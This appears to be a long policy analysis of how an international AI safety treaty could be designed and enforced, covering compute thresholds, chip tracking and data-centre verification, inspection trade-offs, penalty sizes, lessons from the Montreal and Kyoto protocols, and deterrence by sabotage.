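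If Downs and colleagues are right, good compliance with an undemanding AI safety standard would not show that the parties were ready for a demanding one. If the first agreement only required companies to report training runs that they already disclose, nearly everyone would comply, and the parties would learn little about how they would behave under a cap that constrained them. They would need to strengthen detection and penalties before tightening the standard, or at least at the same time.

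The managerial view is most useful for drafting. An AI standard will produce accidental violations if developers cannot tell what counts as a training run, if governments do not know how many chips are on their territory, or if the deadlines are too short. Ambiguity also weakens deterrence by lowering p, the probability that a violation is detected and attributed. Inspectors who find a suspicious run have not established a violation if its operator can plausibly argue that the rules allow it.

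A state may even use an unclear rule to test how far it can go. The treaty limiting missile defences required certain radars to be on the periphery of the national territory. The United States did not react when the Soviet Union placed some as far as 400 kilometres from the border. The Soviet Union then built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Chayes and Chayes report that some observers thought the earlier lack of reaction had contributed to this decision. They argue that more detailed rules are only a partial answer, because precision creates loopholes and even very long treaties still need someone to interpret and revise them.

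### Choosing what to regulate

A good standard limits something that outsiders can observe and that is closely related to the danger. Observability raises p, and a close relation to the danger raises the gain from cooperation because the parties give up less harmless work for the same safety. The main candidates differ considerably in both respects.

| Standard | How observable it is | How well it tracks risk |
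|---|---|---|
| **Compute threshold** | Good for large runs, poor for small ones | Roughly, and worse as algorithms improve |
| **Ban on classes of research** | Poor, especially for small teams | Well, if the parties can define the dangerous work |
| **Required evaluations** | Good for whether a test took place, poor for whether the result is right | Directly, but tests can miss dangers |
| **Minimum safety spending** | Moderate, since companies can relabel costs | Weakly |
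| **Full pause** | Good at known sites if the chips are off, poor at hidden ones | Well, but it also stops harmless work |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but they use compute as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a system's capabilities before training it. Among a model's other properties, the architecture and training algorithms are hard to quantify, and the quality of training data has no standard measure, according to the proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues. The number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, rises with training compute but is harder to monitor.

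Research bans address a weakness of compute limits, because developers can make AI more capable without using more compute. The bans might be partly enforceable because few people have the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that the group critical to frontier development is probably in the hundreds. They expect intelligence services to notice a large secret effort, but a few researchers working on a new approach with ordinary computers could escape attention. The ban's scope would also be contentious, because a phrase such as "research that would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) leaves a lot to interpretation.

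Required evaluations come closest to measuring the danger itself, but small changes in how testers word their questions can significantly alter the results, and no one can anticipate every harmful use. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, argues that a model is probably safe in a given respect if it cannot do the dangerous task in a test, but is not necessarily dangerous if it can, since answering questions about biology is different from helping a novice make a weapon. He recommends starting from tests that would persuade a sceptical policymaker, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts with AI help could make a bioweapon. Unless the parties agree on what a result means, a worrying result could start a dispute instead of stopping a project.

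A minimum level of safety spending would give auditors a sum to check, but a company could count ordinary engineering as safety work, and even honest spending might not make its models safer. Such a rule would be more useful as a supplement than as the main limit. It could, for instance, fund research that all the parties need.

A full pause lets inspectors check that chips are switched off, which is easier than working out what running chips are doing. But it also forbids a great deal of useful work. In the example's terms, a pause may increase p, but it also increases z. Under any of these standards, parties may shift risk to activities the rules do not cover.

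### What two proposed treaties require

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research organisation, combine several of these standards. Their draft agreement regulates training by scale:

- The parties ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- For models that existed before the agreement, they ban further training above 10²³ FLOP.
- A run above 10²² FLOP but below these ceilings needs advance approval. The developer must hand over its code, give supervised access to its data, and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors must both be present and agree in writing before training starts.
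- Runs below 10²² FLOP need no report or permission.

The draft also limits hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, must be in a declared facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The parties have 120 days to locate these clusters and bring them into such facilities. A forbidden training run that stayed under the hardware limit would be very slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that a developer with 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

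A technical body sorts restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must ban. The restrictions cover research on more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, training across many scattered sites, and better AI chips. The body can also exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even when they exceed the main ceiling.

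This would be a very deep agreement, as Downs and colleagues use the term. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the proposed ceiling. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the ceiling. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for such a treaty, and suggest that states could work towards it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

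Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty with audits and the power to order a pause, but they leave its strictness open and name no FLOP threshold. The AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it, and they could add other measures. They or other public bodies would test models above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to the models' inner workings. The institutes could also demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that risks are below a set level. For comparison, the US nuclear regulator set a goal that reactors should suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

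Accredited private firms could carry out the security and governance audits. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute they use. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and, unlike several rival proposals, it has no exemption for a joint international laboratory. States would be responsible for enforcing a pause if the institutes found an unacceptable risk.

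The conditional treaty restricts the parties less at first because developers can continue if they pass the audits. This makes it easier to accept and reduces what a violator would gain. Its weak point is the phrase "unacceptable risk", because two institutes could examine the same model and disagree in good faith, or a government could press its own institute to approve a model it wanted. The MIRI draft avoids much of this problem by using numerical limits, but it would also ban some models that would have done no harm.

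### How better algorithms erode a compute threshold

A fixed compute limit becomes too high as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, based on a 2024 estimate of past progress by Ho and others. At that rate, a capability that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²² FLOP after a little over four years. Anyone with 16 H100s could then take about a week to train, without reporting it, the kind of model that the MIRI draft originally banned.

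The rate is an average, and progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at once, according to the same estimate. Another jump of that size could make the threshold obsolete before the parties noticed. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it use more compute to answer a question, and experts disagree on whether a threshold should count that compute.

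The research ban in the MIRI draft is meant to slow the erosion. If it reduced progress from 3× to an illustrative 1.3× a year, the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP would take about 17 or 18 years instead of four. The compute limit is easier to verify than the research ban, but how long the limit remains useful depends on the ban.

Lowering the threshold every year would keep the permitted capability constant but make detection harder. If the number of chips needed fell by a factor of three each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 1,000 for the same length of time in four years. Scher and colleagues consider data centres with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. In the running example, if this reduced p from 25 to 15 per cent, the parties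 could no longer sustain z = 1 without a penalty. They would have to find better ways of detecting small projects, punish violations more heavily or accept a looser standard.

### Revising the threshold without reopening the bargain

If every revision needed a new treaty, the threshold would soon be out of date, and each negotiation would let the parties reopen everything else. One solution is to put the purpose and main duties in the treaty itself and the numbers in a technical annex that the parties can change by a simpler procedure. Chayes and Chayes note that many regulatory treaties do this, including the Montreal Protocol. In civil aviation, an international body can adopt technical rules that bind all members, though treaties that grant this kind of power often let states opt out. An opt-out would be dangerous in an AI agreement, because a party that kept the old, looser threshold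 would gain an advantage over those that accepted the new one.

Proposals differ on how often to revise the standard. Scholefield and colleagues cite one that calls for a meeting at least once a year and another that suggests a review every couple of months. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 17 per cent in two months and by two-thirds in a year. With annual reviews, the standard would therefore need a larger safety margin.

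In the MIRI draft, the technical body proposes changes, and each member of an executive council (at first only the United States and China) can veto them. If waiting would be a security risk, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The technical body would learn how fast algorithms are improving from the medium-sized training runs it monitors.

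The veto protects both powers from a technical body that oversteps its mandate, but it also lets either one keep an outdated threshold. A country with better algorithms might want this because it could get more out of the same permitted compute. The parties could avoid the problem by agreeing in advance on a schedule for lowering the threshold. For example, it might fall by two-thirds every year unless both powers voted to change the rate, so neither could block the reduction alone. They would still need the emergency power for sudden jumps, and both would have to agree to slow the schedule if the research ban worked better than expected.

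## What verification methods can detect

The detection probability p depends on the methods that inspectors use. In *Part III* of a series on security devices for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that testers thoroughly examine one in every 1,000 finished devices for signs of tampering. In their example, a state slips 1,000 tampered devices into production. The chance that the testers pick none of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, so they catch the batch 63 per cent of the time.

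This assumes that the testers recognise every tampered device they pick. If they recognised only half, they would catch the batch 39 per cent of the time. Smaller violations are also harder to catch. With 100 tampered devices and perfect tests, the chance of detection is about 10 per cent. Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device may be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the monitored system. The same method can therefore have a high p for one kind of violation and a p near zero for another.

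The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. It considers false declarations, hidden data centres, undeclared use of known data centres, and undeclared use of chips scattered over many sites.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

Every large training run needs chips, so many proposals begin by counting them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 survey for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because hidden sites may be hard to find and developers are getting better at training one model across many separate data centres. Chips come from a narrow supply chain. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced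 chips, and TSMC in Taiwan dominates production of those chips, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues.

The parties would enter each chip in a registry with an identifier and an owner. Some chips can identify themselves with a secret digital key. In a simpler method, inspectors could stick glitter on a chip, photograph the random pattern and compare it at the next visit. Chips could also show roughly where they are by answering a signal from a server at a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. However, if a state extracted the chip's key, another machine could answer in its place.

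Tracking chips leaves fewer for a secret training run, but inspectors would have to account for nearly all of them. Suppose inspectors account for 99 per cent of a country's million chips. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for H100s in their draft treaty, the other 10,000 would reach the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day if they worked together without losses. Tracking also misses chips that a state stockpiled before the registry began or makes in secret, and it may miss gaming processors, the best of which are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

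Inspectors who visit a declared data centre can count the chips, install cameras and check later that none have left. Scher and Thiergart think countries could start such visits immediately if the hosts gave access. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to learn few secrets by walking through the building, especially if the host keeps AI hardware away from military equipment. Since there are already millions of AI chips, inspectors could not keep checking them all. They could check everything once, then recheck a random sample and any hardware the operator has repaired.

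Inspectors cannot tell from a visit what the chips are computing, but they can make some violations impractical by controlling the cables. Scher and Thiergart find it especially promising to give each group of chips (128, for example) fast internal connections but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection can carry text to users but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in distributed training. The method requires physical access and monitoring but not access to code, and it probably needs only minor changes to existing technology.

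A state can look for undeclared sites without asking permission by studying satellite images and electricity use. Both can expose a large undeclared data centre, but they reveal very little about the computations inside. Chips spread over many small sites would be harder to spot. The RAND paper treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. Detailed data from the host's electricity grid would help, but an adversary could also use them to plan an attack on the grid.

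### Checking what the chips compute

Checks on training records are meant to catch false declarations, such as a forbidden run reported as routine work. The operator logs what its chips do and gives the inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the log that does not reveal its contents. If the operator later changes the log, it no longer matches the string. The inspectors then choose some entries, and a computer that both sides trust repeats that work to see whether the results match the log. Finally, the inspectors add up the chip-hours. If the confirmed work took up nearly all the available chip time, too little is left for a forbidden run.

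A developer might split a forbidden run into many small jobs. Harack and colleagues argue that random tests would be enough to catch a major attempt. If the developer used 1,000 jobs and inspectors tested each with a probability of one in 200, they would test at least one of them 99 per cent of the time. The inspectors would still have to recognise that the job was part of a larger run. The RAND paper lists as unsolved the related problem of detecting code and data designed to pass a check that repeats only part of the work. Even accurate records may not reveal that a better algorithm has allowed a permitted run to produce a far more capable model than the parties expected.

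Since operators could falsify their logs, several proposals would have the hardware report on its own use. Some recent chips, including Nvidia's H100, already offer confidential computing, which lets outsiders confirm what code is running without seeing the data. But Nvidia did not design the version on the H100's generation of chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and a state can take its time attacking chips on its own territory. New chips with stronger protection would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the total. Rival states would also have to trust them, and no known method can check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

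Separate devices attached to the chips avoid some of these problems. Network taps would record the data that chips exchange, and analogue sensors would measure quantities such as power use. Inspectors could then compare the results with the declared work. Harack and colleagues think that several months of focused effort might be enough to design, build and deploy such devices, partly because the devices could use older, simpler components that both sides can check.

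Scher and Thiergart more cautiously estimate that engineers could design and test one version of a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A FlexHEG is a secure processor that works alongside the AI chip and can, for example, compare the chip's memory with the declared work. Rival blocs could each supply a processor and require the outputs to match, so neither would have to trust the other's. Aarne and Petrie think this arrangement could be affordable if, for example, it raised the overhead from 5 to 10 per cent. None of these devices can detect a run on chips without them.

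### Information from people

Whistleblower programmes and interviews can reveal any kind of violation, including hidden data centres, and need no new technology. They can also reveal work on a forbidden algorithm, which may leave few traces in the hardware but is known to the researchers doing it. Scher and Thiergart think these methods are likely to be effective. The RAND paper calls their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Harack and colleagues expect severe limitations when the stakes are high, since a government can pick loyal staff and keep other witnesses away from the inspectors.

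Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given period. The chance that at least one person reports it is then 18 per cent for a project of 10 people and 87 per cent for a project of 100. If careful selection of staff lowered each person's chance to 0.2 per cent, the larger project's chance of exposure would also fall to 18 per cent. Whistleblowers therefore seem most useful for detecting big projects at ordinary companies and least useful for detecting small military ones.

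Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept communications and break into computers without the other side's consent. But their discoveries do not always raise p, the chance that a violation is both found and attributed. A state that publishes its evidence may reveal its methods, so it may prefer to stay silent. If it does speak, other parties cannot easily check the claim. Aarne and Petrie expect agencies to report suspected violations to an international body, as they do with nuclear weapons technology. The body's inspectors could then look for evidence that they can show to everyone.

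### How ready the methods are

| Method | Readiness in late 2026 | What the inspecting side learns |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip registry** | Possible now with access; secure remote location needs better chips | Who controls how many chips, and perhaps where |
| **Data-centre visits** | Possible now with access | Building layout, hardware and connections |
| **Satellites and power data** | Available now | Rough size of sites; more if the host shares grid data |
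| **Checks on training records** | Need computers that both sides trust | Little if software does the checking, more if people do |
| **Hardware that reports its own use** | Basic versions exist; states could probably defeat them | Little by design, though sensor data may leak |
| **Whistleblowers and interviews** | Ready, but of uncertain effect | Whatever the person knows and tells |
| **National intelligence** | Available now | Often far more than compliance requires |

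Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. A crash programme might cover a few key data centres in about a year, and they estimate that a more robust system covering more compute would take one to three years of intense work. Their assumptions are pessimistic, and include efficient distributed training, rapid algorithmic progress and treaties that cover secret military work. They do not expect the same progress with AI-enabled weapons, because nearly any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy to counter it.

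The RAND paper outlines plausible solutions to every implementation problem it identifies, but warns that states will probably be able to get around the hardware methods until research has advanced substantially. Scher and Thiergart found in 2024 that most methods needed years of development. They still thought countries could verify many agreements at short notice, because more physical access can often make up for missing technology.

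These estimates are more than a year old, but the Oxford timetable starts only when governments make a serious effort, which they do not seem to have made. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, in the newsletter amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support the development of tools for pacing AI. In November, Shih and colleagues were still calling for research and testing. Parties signing an agreement now would have to rely at first on physical access, people and intelligence.

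### Combining methods

The RAND paper proposes six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, analogue sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. It describes them as largely independent and says a full version of each could verify compliance on its own. In practice, several partial versions might have to make up for each other's weaknesses.

Suppose that network taps and analogue sensors each have a 10 per cent chance of detecting a violation in a given period, and whistleblowers have a 5 per cent chance. If the three are independent, the probability that all of them miss it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 77 per cent, so the total chance of detection, p, is about 23 per cent. In the running example, with δ = 0.8 and a penalty of 2, compliance is the better choice if p is at least 20 per cent, so these three rather weak methods are enough when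 combined.

But if the taps and sensors always catch or miss the same violations, having both is no better than having one. The total chance of detection is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5 per cent, and a party does better by cheating. To deter it, the other parties would have to raise the penalty from 2 to about 5.8. If the taps and sensors behaved like a single method in fewer than about 36 per cent of cases and independently in the rest, the total would stay above 20 per cent and the penalty of 2 would still deter cheating.

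The taps and sensors could fail together in several ways. The recordings from both would probably go to trusted computers for analysis, so someone who compromised those computers could defeat both. The same inspectors might install both and overlook the same hidden cable. Above all, the devices work only where the parties have installed them. If a violator trains its model at a hidden site, neither device can detect it, which leaves only the 5 per cent chance of detection through whistleblowers.

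More sensors at declared data centres would not raise p at hidden sites. To bring it back to 20 per cent there, the parties would need another independent method with about a 16 per cent chance of finding those sites.

### The price of transparency

States might not want better inspections even if they were free. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the access that reassures a rival can also reveal weaknesses the rival could exploit in a war. Daley, writing in the security magazine War on the Rocks, applies their argument to AI. Inspectors checking whether a training run stayed below a threshold may also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which data centres are used for national security work.

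In the running example, suppose inspections expose secrets, which lowers each party's payoff by 0.5 per period. Violators undergo inspections too, so C and T both fall by 0.5 and the temptation stays at 2. But mutual compliance is now only 1.5 better than a race, which cuts the loss from a collapse of the agreement from 8 to 6. With a penalty of 2, the required detection probability rises from 20 to 25 per cent. If the new inspections raised p from 20 to only 24 per cent, a party that previously did better by complying would now do better by cheating.

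The severity of this problem depends on the technology. Until the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, states verified nuclear arms agreements with their own satellites and other national means, without admitting foreign inspectors. Daley cites a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that helps to explain why this worked. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, whereas a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons and may stand in a factory full of trade secrets. Data centres fall between the two, because they are large enough to see but the same chips can run a commercial chatbot or analyse intelligence.

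States may resist inspections even when they are not hiding a violation. Harack and colleagues mention that Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors because he feared they would expose the security apparatus protecting his regime. Refusing to admit inspectors is therefore ambiguous evidence of a violation, and an AI agreement would need to specify the consequences of a refusal.

Harack and colleagues think that cryptography can ease the conflict between transparency and security. They note that some earlier researchers, including Vaynman and Volpe, judged AI verification politically infeasible without considering methods that preserve privacy. In their plan, the two sides build and guard a neutral data centre together. The developer sends its encrypted model and records there, and the inspectors send their secret tests. The computers run the tests and release only the verdict.

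If software cannot answer a question, a human assessor on site could examine the material and report only a yes or no. The assessor would still remember what they had seen, so the parties might have to ban them from working for any government or major AI company for some years.

Daley objects that better analysis improves both detection and spying. Software that can spot a forbidden run in harmless-looking data can also extract other information from it. A series of compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also store the data and analyse them again years later with better AI. Daley therefore wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected party check what the systems collected, but thinks it is unproven that this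 can work against a state.

One of the Oxford report's proposals partly supports the objection. Harack and colleagues suggest that militaries could put their chips in sealed shipping containers that would report how the chips were used without revealing the containers' locations. They acknowledge that a rival might set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake, see when each container's sensors reacted and calculate its position. Shielding and less precise sensors would make this harder, but less precise sensors might also miss some tampering.

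The privacy-preserving plan seems to work best when inspectors need only occasional answers about the contents of a model or a log. It works less well when they need continuous measurements, because these reveal patterns even if the contents stay secret. An agreement could reduce this risk by delaying reports, combining them across many sites and deleting the underlying data, though delay would also give a violator more time before detection.

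### What inspection rights have delivered

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than the results of technical calculations. The Soviet side also had to consider how much spying the visits would allow. Other disagreements remained, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

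The difference between three and seven visits a year might have mattered little on its own. If inspectors had chosen at random among 50 ambiguous tremors a year, an invented figure, three visits would have given them a 6 per cent chance of reaching the site of a particular secret test, and seven a 14 per cent chance. Inspectors who could pick the most suspicious tremors would have done better under either offer, so the quality of the seismographs could have mattered as much as the number of visits. An AI agreement that promised a few inspections a year would likewise depend on how well other evidence directed inspectors to the right data centres.

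The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system. Harack and colleagues give two main reasons: effective checks would have intruded on the civilian biotechnology industry and its trade secrets, and the great powers thought it unlikely that secret violations would seriously threaten their security. Daley adds that disputes over biodefence and export controls helped defeat negotiations on a verification protocol. States can accept a ban they cannot verify if they believe a violator would gain little, but they probably would not accept an AI agreement they could not verify, because a violator might gain a decisive lead.

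According to Harack and colleagues, states agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after decades of work on verification. The convention provides for routine inspections of declared sites. If a party suspects another member state of a violation, it can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any place in that state. As far as public records show, no party has demanded one since the convention entered into force in 1997.

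The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred violations, but a government that demands one has to accuse another state openly and risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. These political drawbacks are part of k in the inspection game, so they raise the violation rate unless the inspector has committed to an inspection rate. The right to inspect adds little to p if potential violators expect nobody to use it.

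An AI agreement could make some inspections automatic, so that no party would have to accuse another to start one. Harack and colleagues suggest that if a sealed container of chips stopped communicating for more than a set number of seconds, its owner would have to bring it in for inspection. But chips often break down for ordinary reasons, so inspectors would need other evidence, such as network or power data, to tell a fault from tampering.

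## How large penalties must be, and which threats are believed

If inspectors miss most violations, the penalty for those they find has to make up the difference. Solving the compliance condition for F gives the smallest penalty that deters:

F ≥ (T − C)/p − δ(C − R)/(1 − δ)

The first term is the gain from one period of violation divided by the chance of detection. The second is what the violator loses anyway when the agreement collapses. With the running example's numbers and δ = 0.8, the formula becomes F ≥ 2/p − 8.

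| Detection probability | Penalty needed if the agreement then collapses | Penalty needed if the agreement continues |
|---|---|---|
| **25%** | 0 | 8 |
| **15%** | 5.3 | 13.3 |
| **10%** | 12 | 20 |
| **5%** | 32 | 40 |

The last column applies if the parties punish the violator and then carry on with the agreement. The violator keeps the benefits of future cooperation, which are worth 8 to it, so the penalty has to be 8 larger.

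In the example, complying forever is worth 15, so a penalty of 32 is more than twice everything a party can expect from the agreement. A government is deterred by the penalty it expects, which may be smaller than the one in the treaty. If it thinks there is an even chance that the others will back down, they have to threaten a penalty of 24 to deter it as much as a certain penalty of 12 would.

### Limits on the size of a penalty

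No authority above states can force a state to pay a fine, so a violator will pay only if it prefers paying to leaving the agreement. In the running example, a violator would pay at most 8 to stay in, and a fine of 8 deters violations only if the detection probability p is at least 25 per cent. The parties need the same probability with no fine if they let the agreement collapse after a breach. A voluntary fine is better for the innocent party, which keeps the agreement, but it cannot make up for weak detection. To make up for weak detection, the other parties must be able to impose a loss without the violator's cooperation.

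Punishing a violator usually harms the punisher too. Suppose the punisher loses half a unit for each unit of harm it inflicts, as it might with a trade embargo, and the agreement survives only if it punishes the violator. Saving the agreement is worth 8 to the punisher, so it would inflict at most 16, which is enough to deter if p is at least 12.5 per cent. At 10 per cent, the violator would have to lose 20. The punisher would then lose 10, so it would do better to let the agreement collapse. Harvard's Belfer Center describes the same difficulty in a brief on climate treaties, where trade restrictions would have to be both credible and severe, but severity often makes them less credible.

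The parties would be unwise to impose the maximum penalty for every breach, even if they could. Suppose that slightly exceeding a compute limit brings a gain of 1 and a much larger run brings 2. Inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of detecting either breach, and the penalty for either is 20. Neither breach has a positive expected net gain, but a party that has already committed the small one, by accident or because it misjudged the odds, can gain another 1 by going further without risking a larger penalty. To deter it from going further, the penalty for the larger breach would have to be at least 10 higher than the penalty for the smaller.

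Economists call this marginal deterrence. Detection may provide some of it, since larger violations tend to be easier to find. If inspectors had a 20 per cent chance of finding the larger run, the same penalty of 20 would give an expected penalty of 4 instead of 2, which outweighs the extra gain. If larger breaches are no more likely to be detected, the treaty needs graduated penalties, with the heaviest reserved for a breakout.

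### Forgiveness after a breach

After the parties discover a violation, they can reconsider the threat of a permanent race. Returning to compliance would bring each of them 3 per period and racing only 1, so both would rather forgive. A government that foresees this has little to fear from the threat. Game theorists call this the problem of renegotiation, and they look for punishments that the parties would not agree to drop after a violation.

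In one such punishment, the violator must keep complying for a while as the injured party does what it likes. In the running example, the violator then gets 0 per period and the injured party gets 5. The injured party has no wish to forgive, because its payoff would fall from 5 to 3. The violator would accept up to four periods of this to regain the agreement, but would choose a permanent race over five periods. Four periods reduce its payoff by about 7.1, discounted to the present, so p must be at least 28 per cent, compared with about 42 per cent if both sides race for those four periods.

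An AI agreement could punish a violator by making it halt its large training runs while its rival catches up. This penalty suits an agreement meant to keep two powers level, but not one meant to prevent anyone from building a dangerous system, because it allows the injured party to build one. The second kind of agreement needs penalties that leave its limits in force.

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the economist Scott Barrett (2008) argues that a treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, and warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. In the theory of self-enforcing treaties, no country should gain by staying out, or by joining and then cheating. Countries that punish violations must also be better off carrying out the threat than ignoring the offence. A climate treaty cannot easily meet this last requirement through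 reciprocity alone, because countries that punished a polluter by polluting more would also harm themselves.

### The Montreal and Kyoto protocols

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, and the limits tightened over time, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. It also restricted trade in these chemicals between parties and non-parties, which Barrett, in *More important than what happens in Paris is what happens after Paris*, calls an effective enforcement mechanism.

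Parties have a clear reason to carry out this threat. Refusing imports from outsiders protects their own producers from competitors that face no limits, so the punishment does them little harm and may even help them. The threat also becomes stronger as more countries join, because an outsider can ignore a ban by a tenth of the world market but has hardly anyone left to trade with when nine-tenths has joined.

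It is uncertain how much the trade ban contributed to the Montreal Protocol's success. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) attributes that success to credible sanctions and well-designed compliance procedures. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2011) explains the American decisions to adopt Montreal and reject Kyoto by their perceived costs and benefits to the United States. Similarly, the analysis cited by Downs and colleagues found that Montreal mostly required cuts polluters would accept anyway. If so, the temptation to cheat was small and a modest penalty would have been enough. There seems to be no estimate that separates the effect of the trade ban from these other incentives. The effect of a successful threat is also hard to measure because nobody has to carry it out.

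The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. A year later, Barrett (1998) doubted in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* that it would achieve the promised reductions. Under rules that the parties agreed in 2001, a country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess, plus 30 per cent, out of its allowance for the next period. This penalty worked only if the violator accepted a limit for that period. Canada announced in 2011 that it would leave the protocol, which the United States never ratified. The Belfer Center's brief attributes Kyoto's failure to a lack of enforcement, which left countries with too little reason to comply or take part.

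Kyoto provides only limited evidence about the effect of weak penalties, because cutting greenhouse gases was also more expensive than replacing the few chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol. Daniel Magraw, commenting on Sunstein's article, thought the comparison understated the differences between the two problems. Parties to an AI agreement would probably be strongly tempted to cheat, as they were under Kyoto. But they could use a trade restriction like Montreal's, because so few suppliers make advanced chips.

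### Penalties available against a state

| Penalty | Who bears the cost | How quickly it bites | Whether the parties can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Others stop complying** | Everyone, through a renewed race | As fast as others can train new models | Partly, since the new models remain |
| **No new chips** | The violator and its suppliers | Over years | Yes |
| **Loss of shared computing** | Mainly the violator | Within days | Yes |
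| **Trade measures** | Firms and consumers on both sides | Over months | Yes |
| **Forfeited deposit** | The violator | At once, if a third party holds it | Yes, by repayment |
| **Sabotage or force** | The violator, and the attacker if it retaliates | Within hours or weeks | Mostly not |

The other parties can punish a violator by ceasing to comply themselves, which restarts the race. The strength of that threat depends on how far the violator has got by then. The remaining penalties could count towards F.

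Chip denial is the threat most like the Montreal trade ban. In a post about countries outside its proposed agreement, MIRI argues that their stock of useful chips would shrink as hardware wore out or became obsolete. This threat is serious for a country that imports its chips and plans to train models for many years, but weak against one that can make its own chips, or that has a large stock and hopes to finish within a year. MIRI also suggests banning imports of AI services from non-parties, which might otherwise undercut firms that bear the costs of compliance. Governments would have a commercial reason to carry out this threat, as they did with Montreal.

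With a deposit, nobody has to be persuaded to make a sacrifice after a breach. In the running example, if each party left assets worth 12 with a neutral holder and lost them when found in violation, a detection probability of 10 per cent would be enough. Scher and colleagues mention an AI-specific version, in which parties put key AI infrastructure in third countries that could confiscate or destroy it if a party withdrew. The arrangement depends on finding a suitable holder. A small country might not dare to confiscate a great power's property, and a great power might not leave its most valuable chips anywhere it could not defend them.

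### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence that doesn't depend on a treaty. They expected states to sabotage any rival project that seemed close to superintelligence, and wanted to turn this impulse into a stable system. The fear of sabotage might be enough to make states hold back. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible actions of increasing severity, from cyberattacks and the corruption of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains.

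Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that frontier projects are easy targets because data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. They would tie the threat mainly to "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research without human involvement. They also argue that states should agree on steps of escalation, discuss where the limits lie and allow some verification.

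Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses about as much by halting its project as it would if a rival destroyed the project. Suppose a sabotaged violator in the running example ends up with 3, the same as if it had complied. Violating is then worthwhile if there is any chance of getting 5. If sabotage left the violator with 1, it would still try if it thought its chance of getting 5 was better than even. To deter violations, sabotage therefore has to do more than cancel the project's gains, or succeed nearly every time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would still slow a determined rival, which would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous methods.

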